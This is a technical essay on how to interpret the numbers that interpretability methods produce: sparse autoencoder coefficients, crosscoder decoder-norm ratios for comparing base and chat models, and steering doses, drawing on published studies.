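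*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats each learned variable as a measurement of a hidden one, connected to it by a *measurement function*. A learned variable can replace the hidden one in a calculation if the result stays the same. For example, suppose the outcomes are 0 and 3 with a treatment, and 2 and 2 without it. The treatment lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. If the learned variable is the cube of the true outcome, the values become 0 and 27 with the treatment and 8 and 8 without it, so the treatment seems to raise the average from 8 to 13.5. Cubing reverses the sign of the effect, but it loses no information, so it leaves mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, unchanged.

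Yao and colleagues also show why a high R² is poor evidence that a variable has been isolated. In one simulation, a representation trained to capture only the first of three related variables predicted it with an R² of 0.998. It also predicted the other two with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because they were correlated with the first. When the researchers mixed the other two into the representation, R² for the first was still 0.94. They instead test whether the representation still depends on the other variables once the first is known, and count the results that differ from what was intended. The average count was 0.12 for the original representation and 2 for the mixed one.

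### Stating the assumptions

A claim about a direction therefore depends on assumptions about what the evidence has ruled out, but interpretability papers seldom state them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation measure, such as the effect of removing a component, instead of stating the assumptions needed to make it evidence for the causal claim.

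The ten papers were chosen deliberately and coded by only one person, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders also found no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which are unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues found a related pattern in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

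Lin and Liu recommend that authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Park, Choe and Veitch had already done much of this for the causal inner product in 2023. They derived how much freedom training leaves in the choice of coordinates, gave the assumption that reduces it a number, and said which choices were still arbitrary. Readers can therefore tell that the paper's right angles depend on an assumption about the vocabulary, and that its other cosines also depend on a convention.

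## Sparse autoencoder features: what the unit and the zero mean

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, and people name them afterwards, whereas word-pair directions start from concepts that researchers choose in advance. Researchers call each learned direction a *feature* and its coefficient on a given token the *feature activation*. In most designs the coefficient can't be negative, and it is zero on most tokens. A coefficient of 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much of a concept as a coefficient of 2, and a coefficient of 0 doesn't necessarily mean none of it, even though this looks like a ratio scale with a true zero.

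Two papers from the AI company Anthropic did much to establish the method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) expressed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model in terms of 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

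The *encoder* computes a score w·h + b for each feature, where h is the activation, and replaces negative scores with zero to give the coefficient z. Each feature's encoder is therefore a linear probe with negative scores set to zero.

The *decoder* multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction d and adds up the results, along with a constant vector:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

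(squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ means fewer active features.

A feature therefore has two vectors, w for reading the activation and d for rebuilding it, much as a word-pair concept has one direction for measuring and another for intervening. These vectors need not be parallel, even though the feature has only one name.

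### The unit of a coefficient

A coefficient of 4 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes the vector (2.4, 3.2). So does a coefficient of 2 on the direction (1.2, 1.6). In general, for any positive c,

zd = (z/c)(cd),

so the reconstruction doesn't determine the unit of z. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that this ambiguity also lets an autoencoder evade the penalty. If every direction becomes ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls by 90 per cent.

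Rescaling a feature changes all its coefficients by the same factor, so the ratio between its coefficients on two tokens stays the same. But rescaling changes how the feature compares with others. If feature A has a coefficient of 4 and feature B has 3, doubling the length of A's direction reduces A's coefficient to 2 and reverses the order.

Researchers remove the ambiguity by convention. Many autoencoders keep every decoder direction at length 1. Where the lengths vary, researchers can multiply each coefficient by the length of its direction, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, do. Both conventions make the coefficient equal to the length of the vector that the feature contributes. (Crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on two models at once, put the decoder lengths themselves to use.)

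Suppose a feature for French text and a feature for legal text both have a coefficient of 3 on the same text. Each contributes a vector of length 3, but this doesn't make the text as French as it is legal, because nobody has defined a common scale for the two properties. Researchers can also divide each coefficient by the largest value observed for its feature, which can give a different answer. If the French feature's maximum is 6 and the legal feature's is 30, the French feature is at half its maximum and the legal feature at a tenth. But the unit then depends on which texts the researcher ran.

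Even the lengths depend on how the activations are scaled. Each neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. If we doubled all the weights going into one neuron and halved those coming out, its activations would double but the model would behave exactly as before. A direction that includes that neuron would then contribute a longer vector. In a LLaMA model, normalisation prevents this kind of rescaling between layers.

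Preprocessing can also affect comparisons of a single feature across inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) scales every activation to length 1 before encoding it. Suppose two activations had lengths of 50 and 100 before scaling, and a feature's coefficients on them are 0.3 and 0.2. The feature has the larger coefficient on the first activation, but in the network's original units it contributes more to the second (0.2 × 100 = 20) than to the first (0.3 × 50 = 15).

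### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect on ratios. Suppose the directions are all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and the true coefficient of one feature is a. The objective then splits into a separate part for each feature:

(a − z)² + λz.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − z) + λ = 0, so the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5. If the true coefficient is 2, the loss is 0 + 2 = 2 at z = 2 but 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 at z = 1.5, so minimizing the loss makes the coefficient too small. The table gives the results for true coefficients of 0.4, 2 and 4.

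| Design | 0.4, 2 and 4 become | Third minus second | Third ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.4, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 0, 1.5, 3.5 | 2 | 2.33 |
| L1 penalty, then multiplied by 1.2 | 0, 1.8, 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.33 |
| Cutoff at 0.5, no penalty | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cutoff at 0.5, then rounded to 0 or 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty leaves the difference between the two larger coefficients unchanged but raises their ratio from 2 to 2.33. Multiplying each feature's coefficients by a fitted constant, a correction that Gao and colleagues attribute to Wright and Sharkey, can correct their average. It can't restore the ratio, because multiplying both coefficients by the same constant leaves their ratio at 2.33.

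Real dictionaries have more directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and the amount the penalty subtracts from a feature's coefficient depends on which other features are active. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers a feature's coefficient by 0.5 when only that feature is active, but by only 0.33 when both are. A feature with true coefficients of 2 on its own and 4 alongside the other would therefore get 1.5 and 3.67, and the difference would grow from 2 to 2.17.

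Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed, then looked for the positive coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. These coefficients were larger on average than the originals in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, as expected, but not in autoencoders without one.

Several designs avoid the problem by separating the choice of active features from the size of their coefficients. *Gated* autoencoders use one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to estimate its coefficient. *Thresholded* autoencoders, such as JumpReLU, set every score below a positive cutoff to zero and leave higher scores unchanged, as in the fourth row of the table. *TopK* autoencoders keep the k highest scores on each token, set the rest to zero, and need no penalty.

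### When training leaves the coefficients open

Removing the penalty can make the coefficients themselves less determinate. Consider three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). There are many ways to rebuild the activation (10, 0) from them:

- coefficients 10, 0 and 0
- coefficients 0, 10 and 10
- coefficients 5, 5 and 5

A TopK autoencoder with k = 3 has the same reconstruction loss for all three decompositions, because each is exact and uses at most three features. An L1 penalty is lowest for the first, whose coefficients add up to 10 instead of 20 or 15. So the third feature's coefficient could be 0, 5 or 10 on the same activation, and these differences don't come from the choice of unit.

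Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this happens on a large scale. Language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few entries on a few tokens. As a result, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders several times on the same model from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions worsen when the feature's coefficient is set to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

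These features each cover part of the dominant direction, and their other components cancel, like the 0.87 and −0.87 in the example. Setting one of them to zero breaks the cancellation. If the coefficients are 0, 10 and 10, removing the last changes the reconstruction from (10, 0) to (5, 8.7), which adds a large sideways component that was not in the activation. In four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two parts of this change, the sideways part alone reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. A feature can therefore rank as important because of how a particular autoencoder divided up the activation, regardless of the concept the feature is named after.

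Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. The penalty therefore helps determine which features the autoencoder learns, although it also distorts ratios. Removing the dominant component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards also raised the share, to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models.

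The problem mostly affects the features ranked most important. Features that share the dominant direction make up only about 1 per cent of those in use, and two Gemma 2 models with less dominant components didn't show the pattern. But even after Delisle and Tan separated out the dominant component, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recurred between runs. The rest have no matching feature in another run, so their coefficients can't be compared between runs.

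### What a coefficient of zero means

When a feature's activation is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the decoder's reconstruction. Because this is a natural zero, we can say that a feature contributes twice as much to one reconstruction as to another. A zero activation doesn't imply that the concept in the feature's name is absent from the text or from the model's activation.

The encoder outputs zero for any score below its threshold. Scores of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, although a small change in the model's activation would have turned the feature on in the first case but not the second. The constant b determines the threshold, and training sets b to balance reconstruction against sparsity, so the threshold need not fall at the point where the concept disappears.

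In a TopK autoencoder, whether a feature's coefficient is zero also depends on the other features' scores. Suppose k is 2 and a feature scores 1.9 on two tokens. If the two highest scores among the other features are 3 and 2 on the first token, and 3 and 0.5 on the second, the feature's coefficient is 0 on the first token and 1.9 on the second.

A feature may be zero where a concept is present because another feature represents the concept there. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. In their random sample of text, it was zero on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those five. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually responds only to the second. Interpreting a zero as "not Arabic" would be wrong in both cases.

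Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two forms of this problem. In *splitting*, several features divide up one concept. In *absorption*, a specialised feature also takes over a broader property. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for animals and another for dogs. If the dog feature's direction includes the component for animals in general, the animal feature can be zero on "dog" without making the reconstruction worse. They conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

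Some features, called *dead* features, are zero everywhere, so their zeros give no information about the text. Gao and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were in use. The others did not activate once in 10 million tokens.

A concept can also lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even if every feature related to that concept is zero. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training computation.

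Some newer autoencoders allow negative coefficients, so one feature can represent both ends of a contrast. A zero on a feature that runs from formal to informal would suggest neutral language. In a standard autoencoder, a formality feature would be zero on both neutral and informal text.

### Names from activating examples

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts where its coefficient is largest. Bricken and colleagues checked how well the Arabic-script label fits at smaller coefficients. They estimated how much more likely each token was in Arabic script than in the training data overall, and used this score to classify the tokens that activated the feature. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were Arabic, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature were. The share was 98 per cent where the coefficient was above 5, and 25 per cent where the feature was barely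 active. A feature for DNA sequences showed a similar pattern. All ten random examples with a coefficient above 6 were DNA, while many tokens with low coefficients didn't fit their definition of a DNA sequence, which was narrower than the feature.

The feature is unreliable at low activations partly because Arabic is rare in the training data. The odds that a token is Arabic are about 1 to 770 in the data as a whole and 1 to 3 (the 25 per cent above) where the feature is barely active, so even a tiny coefficient multiplies the odds by roughly 250. If half of the tokens in another collection of texts were Arabic, and the feature behaved in the same way on Arabic and non-Arabic tokens, more than 99 per cent of the tokens on which it was barely active would be Arabic.

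Rarity doesn't explain every case. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in the small model SmolLM2-135M that responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range and to a wider variety of non-code text in the bottom 30%.

A feature's name can be too broad, as well as wrong for low activations. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. Quirke and colleagues found the same problem in a feature with perfect scores from an automated test. Its explanation was the verb "search" and its variants, but the feature didn't respond to "Search" in a list of book titles. The test missed this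 because it drew its inactive examples at random, and random text seldom contains the word.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected activating examples. For moderate evidence, the description must predict which new texts activate the feature and which don't. Stronger evidence also requires tests on difficult negative examples, such as other uses of "search", and a check that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well. Their survey also cites Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on randomised language models and found that, in several settings, standard interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. So a good average score doesn't show that the features reflect something the model has learned.

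### Intensity, confidence or presence

If a feature's name is right, a larger coefficient could mean at least three things. The text might have more of the property, as a furious letter has more anger than an irritated one (*intensity*). The property might be more likely to be there (*confidence*). Or it might matter only whether the coefficient is zero, with its exact size reflecting something else (*presence*).

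A token either is in Arabic script or isn't, so the Arabic feature's coefficient can't measure degrees of the property. It is better read as confidence that the token is Arabic, because the share of Arabic tokens rises with the coefficient. But the coefficient isn't proportional to the evidence. A coefficient near zero multiplies the odds by 250, which adds about 5.5 to the log-odds, and a coefficient above 5 multiplies them by nearly 40,000, which adds about 10.5, less than twice as much. This is also the confidence a person could have after seeing the coefficient, which need not be the model's own.

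Showing that a coefficient measures intensity would require a property that comes in degrees and an independent ranking of texts, such as human ratings of anger. Even then, the coefficient could measure closeness to a typical example rather than an amount. Michaud and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on points around a circle learn features that each cover one arc. An encoder score w·h + b is highest at the point of the circle closest to w and falls off on both sides. A feature for one range of colours would therefore have a larger coefficient for a more typical shade, and the same smaller coefficient for two different shades equally far from it on either side.

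Quirke and colleagues worried that uninterpretable information might be hidden in the exact sizes of autoencoder coefficients, so they trained versions in which every coefficient is either 0 or 1, recording only whether a feature is present. Most were *transcoders*, which predict the output of one of the network's components from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. The binary versions reconstructed less accurately than versions with ordinary coefficients and harmed the language model's predictions more when inserted into it, which is evidence that coefficient sizes carry information.

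The lost information may have had little to do with the named concepts. To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples across its activation range, then use the explanation to predict where the feature was active. In SmolLM2-135M, the binary features scored at least as well as the continuous ones on average. Their advantage disappeared when each feature was weighted by how often it was active, because the binary versions had more features that were active extremely often and made no sense. One was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature exceeded 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features had absorbed information normally carried by low activations. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary features scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests,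 but this result comes from a single training run.

In a further test, Quirke and colleagues trained classifiers to detect labelled concepts from a few features. After they fine-tuned both kinds of transcoder, the binary features did better than the continuous ones at three of the four layers tested, for example scoring 67.8 against 60.4 at layer 9. Knowing which features are active can therefore be enough to tell whether a text contains a concept, but this may not hold for concepts that vary in degree. They suggest that future autoencoders should mix binary and continuous features, because some concepts suit one and some the other. They don't recommend binary autoencoders for most purposes.

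### Coefficient and effect

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, each feature's effect on the output scores is linear in its coefficient, apart from a final normalisation step, so doubling the coefficient roughly doubles the effect. For deeper models, they offer only heuristic arguments that a large coefficient means a large influence on what the model does, except that the effect must grow with the coefficient when the coefficient is small enough.

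The comparison can fail badly across features. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical score for how closely their activations track the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations by only a quarter as much. They selected the example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

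Their general argument is about identifiability. Suppose an activation has two entries and the second is 0 on every prompt in the data. Two formulas for the output, the first entry alone and the first entry plus five times the second, then give the same result on every prompt. But adding 1 to the second entry leaves the output unchanged under one formula and raises it by 5 under the other. No correlation, ranking or probe computed from those prompts can distinguish the two formulas. The same problem arises whenever an intervention moves activations in a direction that the data don't cover. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, which compared at most eleven prompts at a time, nearly all of a typical change lay in such directions.

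Researchers with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions from gradients had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the single-feature removals that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a linear probe. So even if a feature's activations identify a concept well, anyone who sets its coefficient by hand to change the model's behaviour needs separate evidence about the result.

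## Crosscoders: a ratio that is well defined and can still mislead

The unit of a sparse autoencoder's coefficient is a convention. A *crosscoder*, which is an autoencoder trained on two models at once, provides a ratio in which that unit cancels. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to study what fine-tuning changed, for example when a developer turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions.

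Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models process the same text, and the encoder combines their two activations into a single list of coefficients. Each model then has its own decoder:

ĥ(base) = z₁d₁(base) + z₂d₂(base) + … + constant

ĥ(chat) = z₁d₁(chat) + z₂d₂(chat) + … + constant.

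A feature therefore has one coefficient on a token but two decoder directions. If the length, or *norm*, of its base direction is near zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and researchers call it exclusive to the chat model. If the two norms are similar, they call it shared. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared.

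### What the ratio presupposes

Suppose a feature's decoder directions have norms of 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. If we halve the feature's coefficients and double both directions, the norms become 2 and 6 and the reconstructions stay the same. The ratio is still 3, so it doesn't depend on the unit of the coefficient.

Researchers report this ratio in different forms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use Lindsey and colleagues' relative norm difference,

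½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b)),

where b and c are the base and chat norms. Others, including Delisle and Tan, use the chat model's share, c/(b + c). Norms of 1 and 3 give 0.83 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second. The two scales rank features identically, but a cutoff of 0.9 requires the chat norm to be five times the base norm on the first and nine times on the second. The number of "exclusive" features depends on which formula the researcher used.

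The ratio also changes if we rescale one model's activations. The overall scale of a LLaMA model's activations between layers is arbitrary. It cancels in a ratio taken within one model, but two models can have different scales. If we doubled the base model's activations and adjusted its weights to keep its outputs the same, the base decoder direction would have to double in length, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5.

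Saying that a feature is "three times as strong in the chat model" therefore assumes that equal lengths in the two models' activations count as equal amounts. Researchers commonly divide each model's activations by their average size before training the crosscoder to make the lengths comparable. Models of different widths need a further correction. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a model whose activations have 1,536 entries with models that have up to 3,584, and divides each norm by the square root of the number of entries. Minder and colleagues noticed that their chat model had larger activations than its base model, which moved the shared features towards the chat end of the scale. They take this to mean that the chat model amplifies what the two have in common. Dividing by average size would have removed much of the shift.

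A decoder norm of exactly zero stays zero whatever scaling factor we choose. But training can produce that zero even when both models have the feature, so it isn't reliable evidence that the feature is exclusive to one model.

### How a penalty makes shared features look exclusive

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder minimises the squared reconstruction error for both models plus an L1 penalty,

λ × the sum over features of z × (b + c).

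They could have used the norm of the two directions taken together, √(b² + c²), instead of b + c. The choice matters when one norm is small. If c is 1 and b is 0.1, setting b to zero reduces the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes small norms to zero, which helps find features that belong to only one model. But Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can misclassify features that belong to both.

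They call the first *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and when it is on it adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each length, as in an ordinary autoencoder, which leaves 1.5 and 0, so a true ratio of 4 becomes infinite. The base model's part of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

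The second is *Latent Decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, of length 1, but the sets of texts on which they use it overlap only partly. On a text where both use it, a shared feature with coefficient z adds λz × (1 + 1) to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with coefficient z, add λz × 1 each, for the same total. The pair can also cover the texts where only one model uses the concept, so the crosscoder may learn the pair instead of a shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine of 1 between the two features' directions.

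### The scaling test

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. They look for the multiplier β(base) that minimises

the sum over texts of ‖β × z × d(chat) − h(base)‖²,

find β(chat) in the same way from the chat model's activations, and divide the first by the second. A result near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, if nothing else in the activations lines up with the feature, the result is 0.5/2 = 0.25, while the decoder norms give 0.

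They then repeat the fit on two parts of the base model's activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error left over. If the feature is in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, other features are supplying it and the cause is decoupling. A feature counts as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cutoffs also require the two models' activations to be on comparable scales, because doubling the base model's activations would double β(base).

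Minder and colleagues applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. Their ratios on the reconstruction overlapped considerably with those of shared features, and their ratios on the error reached about 0.5. So the division into three groups came largely from the penalty.

They also trained a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which has no penalty on norms and so doesn't push small ones to zero. It scores each feature on each token by z × (b + c) and keeps the highest scores across a batch of texts, up to an average of k per token. This discourages decoupling, because a pair of exclusive features uses up two of those places and a shared feature uses only one. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. Its relative norm differences also agreed well with the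 scaling test, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 for the two ratios.

A causal experiment supported the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues added the chat-decoder contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output diverged from the chat model's own. They selected features from the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 and from the 3,176 with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the BatchTopK set, the half with the higher norm differences cut the divergence by 50 per cent over the opening tokens of a reply, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the L1 set, the corresponding half did about as well as the other half or worse. When they ranked the L1 features by the scaling test instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK.

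Both crosscoders use the same formula for the ratio, and changing the unit of the coefficient doesn't affect the ratio in either. But a higher ratio went with a larger contribution to chat behaviour in only one of them. The ratio needs this invariance to have a definite value that researchers can test, but invariance can't show that the value tracks the difference they have in mind.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. It favours a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so the crosscoder may miss a feature that is new in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but the number that passed the scaling test did not increase. The features also miss some of the difference between the models. Over full replies, the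 part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did.

### Doubling one component

We don't know the true differences between real models, so it helps to test the ratio on activations whose differences are known. Delisle and Tan, who studied the effect of massive activations on ordinary autoencoders, did this with Pythia-1.4B. They trained crosscoders on two identical copies of its layer-12 activations, and on two copies that differed only because they had doubled the dominant component in the second.

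Neither pair contains anything exclusive. In the doubled pair, a feature that lies wholly along the dominant component should have a ratio of 2, and one at right angles to it should have a ratio of 1. No feature should come near the ratio of 9 that Delisle and Tan require to call it exclusive. Their crosscoders found no exclusive features in either pair with TopK, the summed penalty or the joint penalty, so the difference in amount did not create false exclusives. This is a mild test, though, because the doubled component is large in both copies and so is unlikely to shrink to zero in either.

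The same pair shows that the usual normalisation can mislead. The dominant component accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in this layer, so doubling it makes the second copy's activations about 1.97 times as large overall. The table shows the expected ratios of the second copy to the first, before and after dividing each copy's activations by their average size.

| Feature | Original units | Each copy divided by its average size |
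|---|---|---|
| Along the doubled component | 2 | 1.01 |
| At right angles to it | 1 | 0.51 |

After normalisation, the one component that changed looks shared, and everything that stayed the same looks half as strong in the second copy. Delisle and Tan avoid this by converting the norms back to the original units before comparing them. Whether that is better than using the normalised ratios depends on why the activations differ in size. If one model's activations were larger by a common factor that had no effect on its behaviour, the normalised ratios would be better.

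Delisle and Tan's other two pairs were layers 12 and 16 of the same model, and layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end of training. Here the number of exclusive features depended heavily on the strength of the summed penalty:

| λ | Layer 12 only | Layer 16 only | Step 71,000 only | Final step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.27% | 20.75% | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| 0.003 | 0.06% | 7.11% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
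| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.07% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The joint penalty and TopK gave none. The activations are the same in every row, so a statement such as "13 per cent of features disappeared during training" would mainly describe the setting of λ. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, since it should produce more exclusive features as the penalty grows. The figures come from one training run per setting. The weakest penalty also produced little sparsity, with over 2,400 of the 8,192 features active on a typical token.

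This affects how much one can conclude from features with extreme norm shares. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and a version fine-tuned on examples, and another on the base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Most features had a norm share near 0.5 in both crosscoders, and the two kinds of training differed in the rare features with extreme shares. This difference is informative only if the penalty, or whatever else keeps the features sparse, has the same effect on both crosscoders.

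The individual features were unstable too. Only about 3 to 4 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred when Delisle and Tan retrained from another random start, even for the two identical copies. Removing the dominant component from both inputs before training raised the share to 83 to 93 per cent, while normalising the inputs made little difference.

### What equal norms leave out

A ratio of norms doesn't depend on direction. If a feature's decoder directions are (2, 0) in one model and (−2, 0) in the other, the ratio is 1 and the feature counts as shared, even though it pushes the two models' activations in opposite directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models of different designs and found features whose decoder directions had cosines near −1. The norms in that comparison also didn't fall into three clear groups, and the paper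 had to move the cutoffs for exclusive features to 0.3 and 0.7. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses both the norms and the angle between the two directions to separate shared features that fine-tuning preserved from those it redirected.

Another response is to decide in advance which features are exclusive. A dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder direction at zero. Their norm ratios are infinite by construction, so other evidence is needed to show that the features are exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tested how well features transfer between a Llama and a Qwen model. By that measure, the reserved features were more exclusive than the 500 features with the most extreme norm ratios for each model in a standard crosscoder.

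Norms also don't measure how often a model uses a feature. Minder and colleagues call this a major limitation, because a concept that is new in the chat model can look the same as an old concept that the chat model uses on different texts. Yu and colleagues address this in a study of *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained each crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. The student's norm shares before and after distillation were almost identical.

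To see whether the students used their features differently, Yu and colleagues put one student's activation h into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. If the encoder weights for the two student inputs are W₁ and W₂, the students' contribution to the score is W₁h + W₂h = (W₁ + W₂)h. Because the two students' activations are so similar, training determines W₁ + W₂ well but leaves W₁ − W₂ close to its random starting value. Repeating the substitution for each student shows which features are active before and after distillation. The method also requires rescaling each student's activations to the same average norm, because a feature is active only above a fixed threshold.

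With one teacher, a feature that responds to the word "Wait" in the student's reasoning was active 35 per cent less often after distillation, close to the teacher's own 34 per cent. Yu and colleagues also tested whether such changes in feature use affect accuracy. Some students had first trained on the teacher's answers, which made distillation work better. When the researchers imposed the resulting changes in feature use on a student that had skipped this training, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to that of a student that had received it. Imposing the same changes on shuffled features did not have this effect.

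## Steering strength: can an intervention supply the unit?

Yu and colleagues could test what a change in feature use does because they imposed the change themselves. Steering does this with a single direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation,

h → h + αv,

and observes how the model's answers change. The multiple α is the steering coefficient, or *dose*. Unlike a probe's reading or an autoencoder's coefficient, a dose has an effect that anyone can measure, so perhaps the effect can supply the unit that the other numbers lack.

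### The case for yes

Suppose v has length 3, and adding it once raises the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 1.5. We could define one unit of this direction as the amount that raises the log-odds by 1, which is two-thirds of v. Someone who first scales v to length 1 would need a coefficient of 2 to get the same effect, and would end up adding the same vector. The unit therefore doesn't depend on the length of v. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either, because the coordinate changes that alter cosines leave every probability unchanged. Pharmacologists first defined the unit of insulin in a similar way, by how much a dose lowered a fasting rabbit's blood sugar.

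Steering also provides a way to combine amounts, which deceptiveness seemed to lack. Adding v twice is like laying two rods end to end, and an experiment can check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. We would also name the direction after its effect, whatever texts the vector came from.

All this works exactly for word-pair directions at the output layer, after the last normalisation, where doubling the steering strength doubles the effect in every context.

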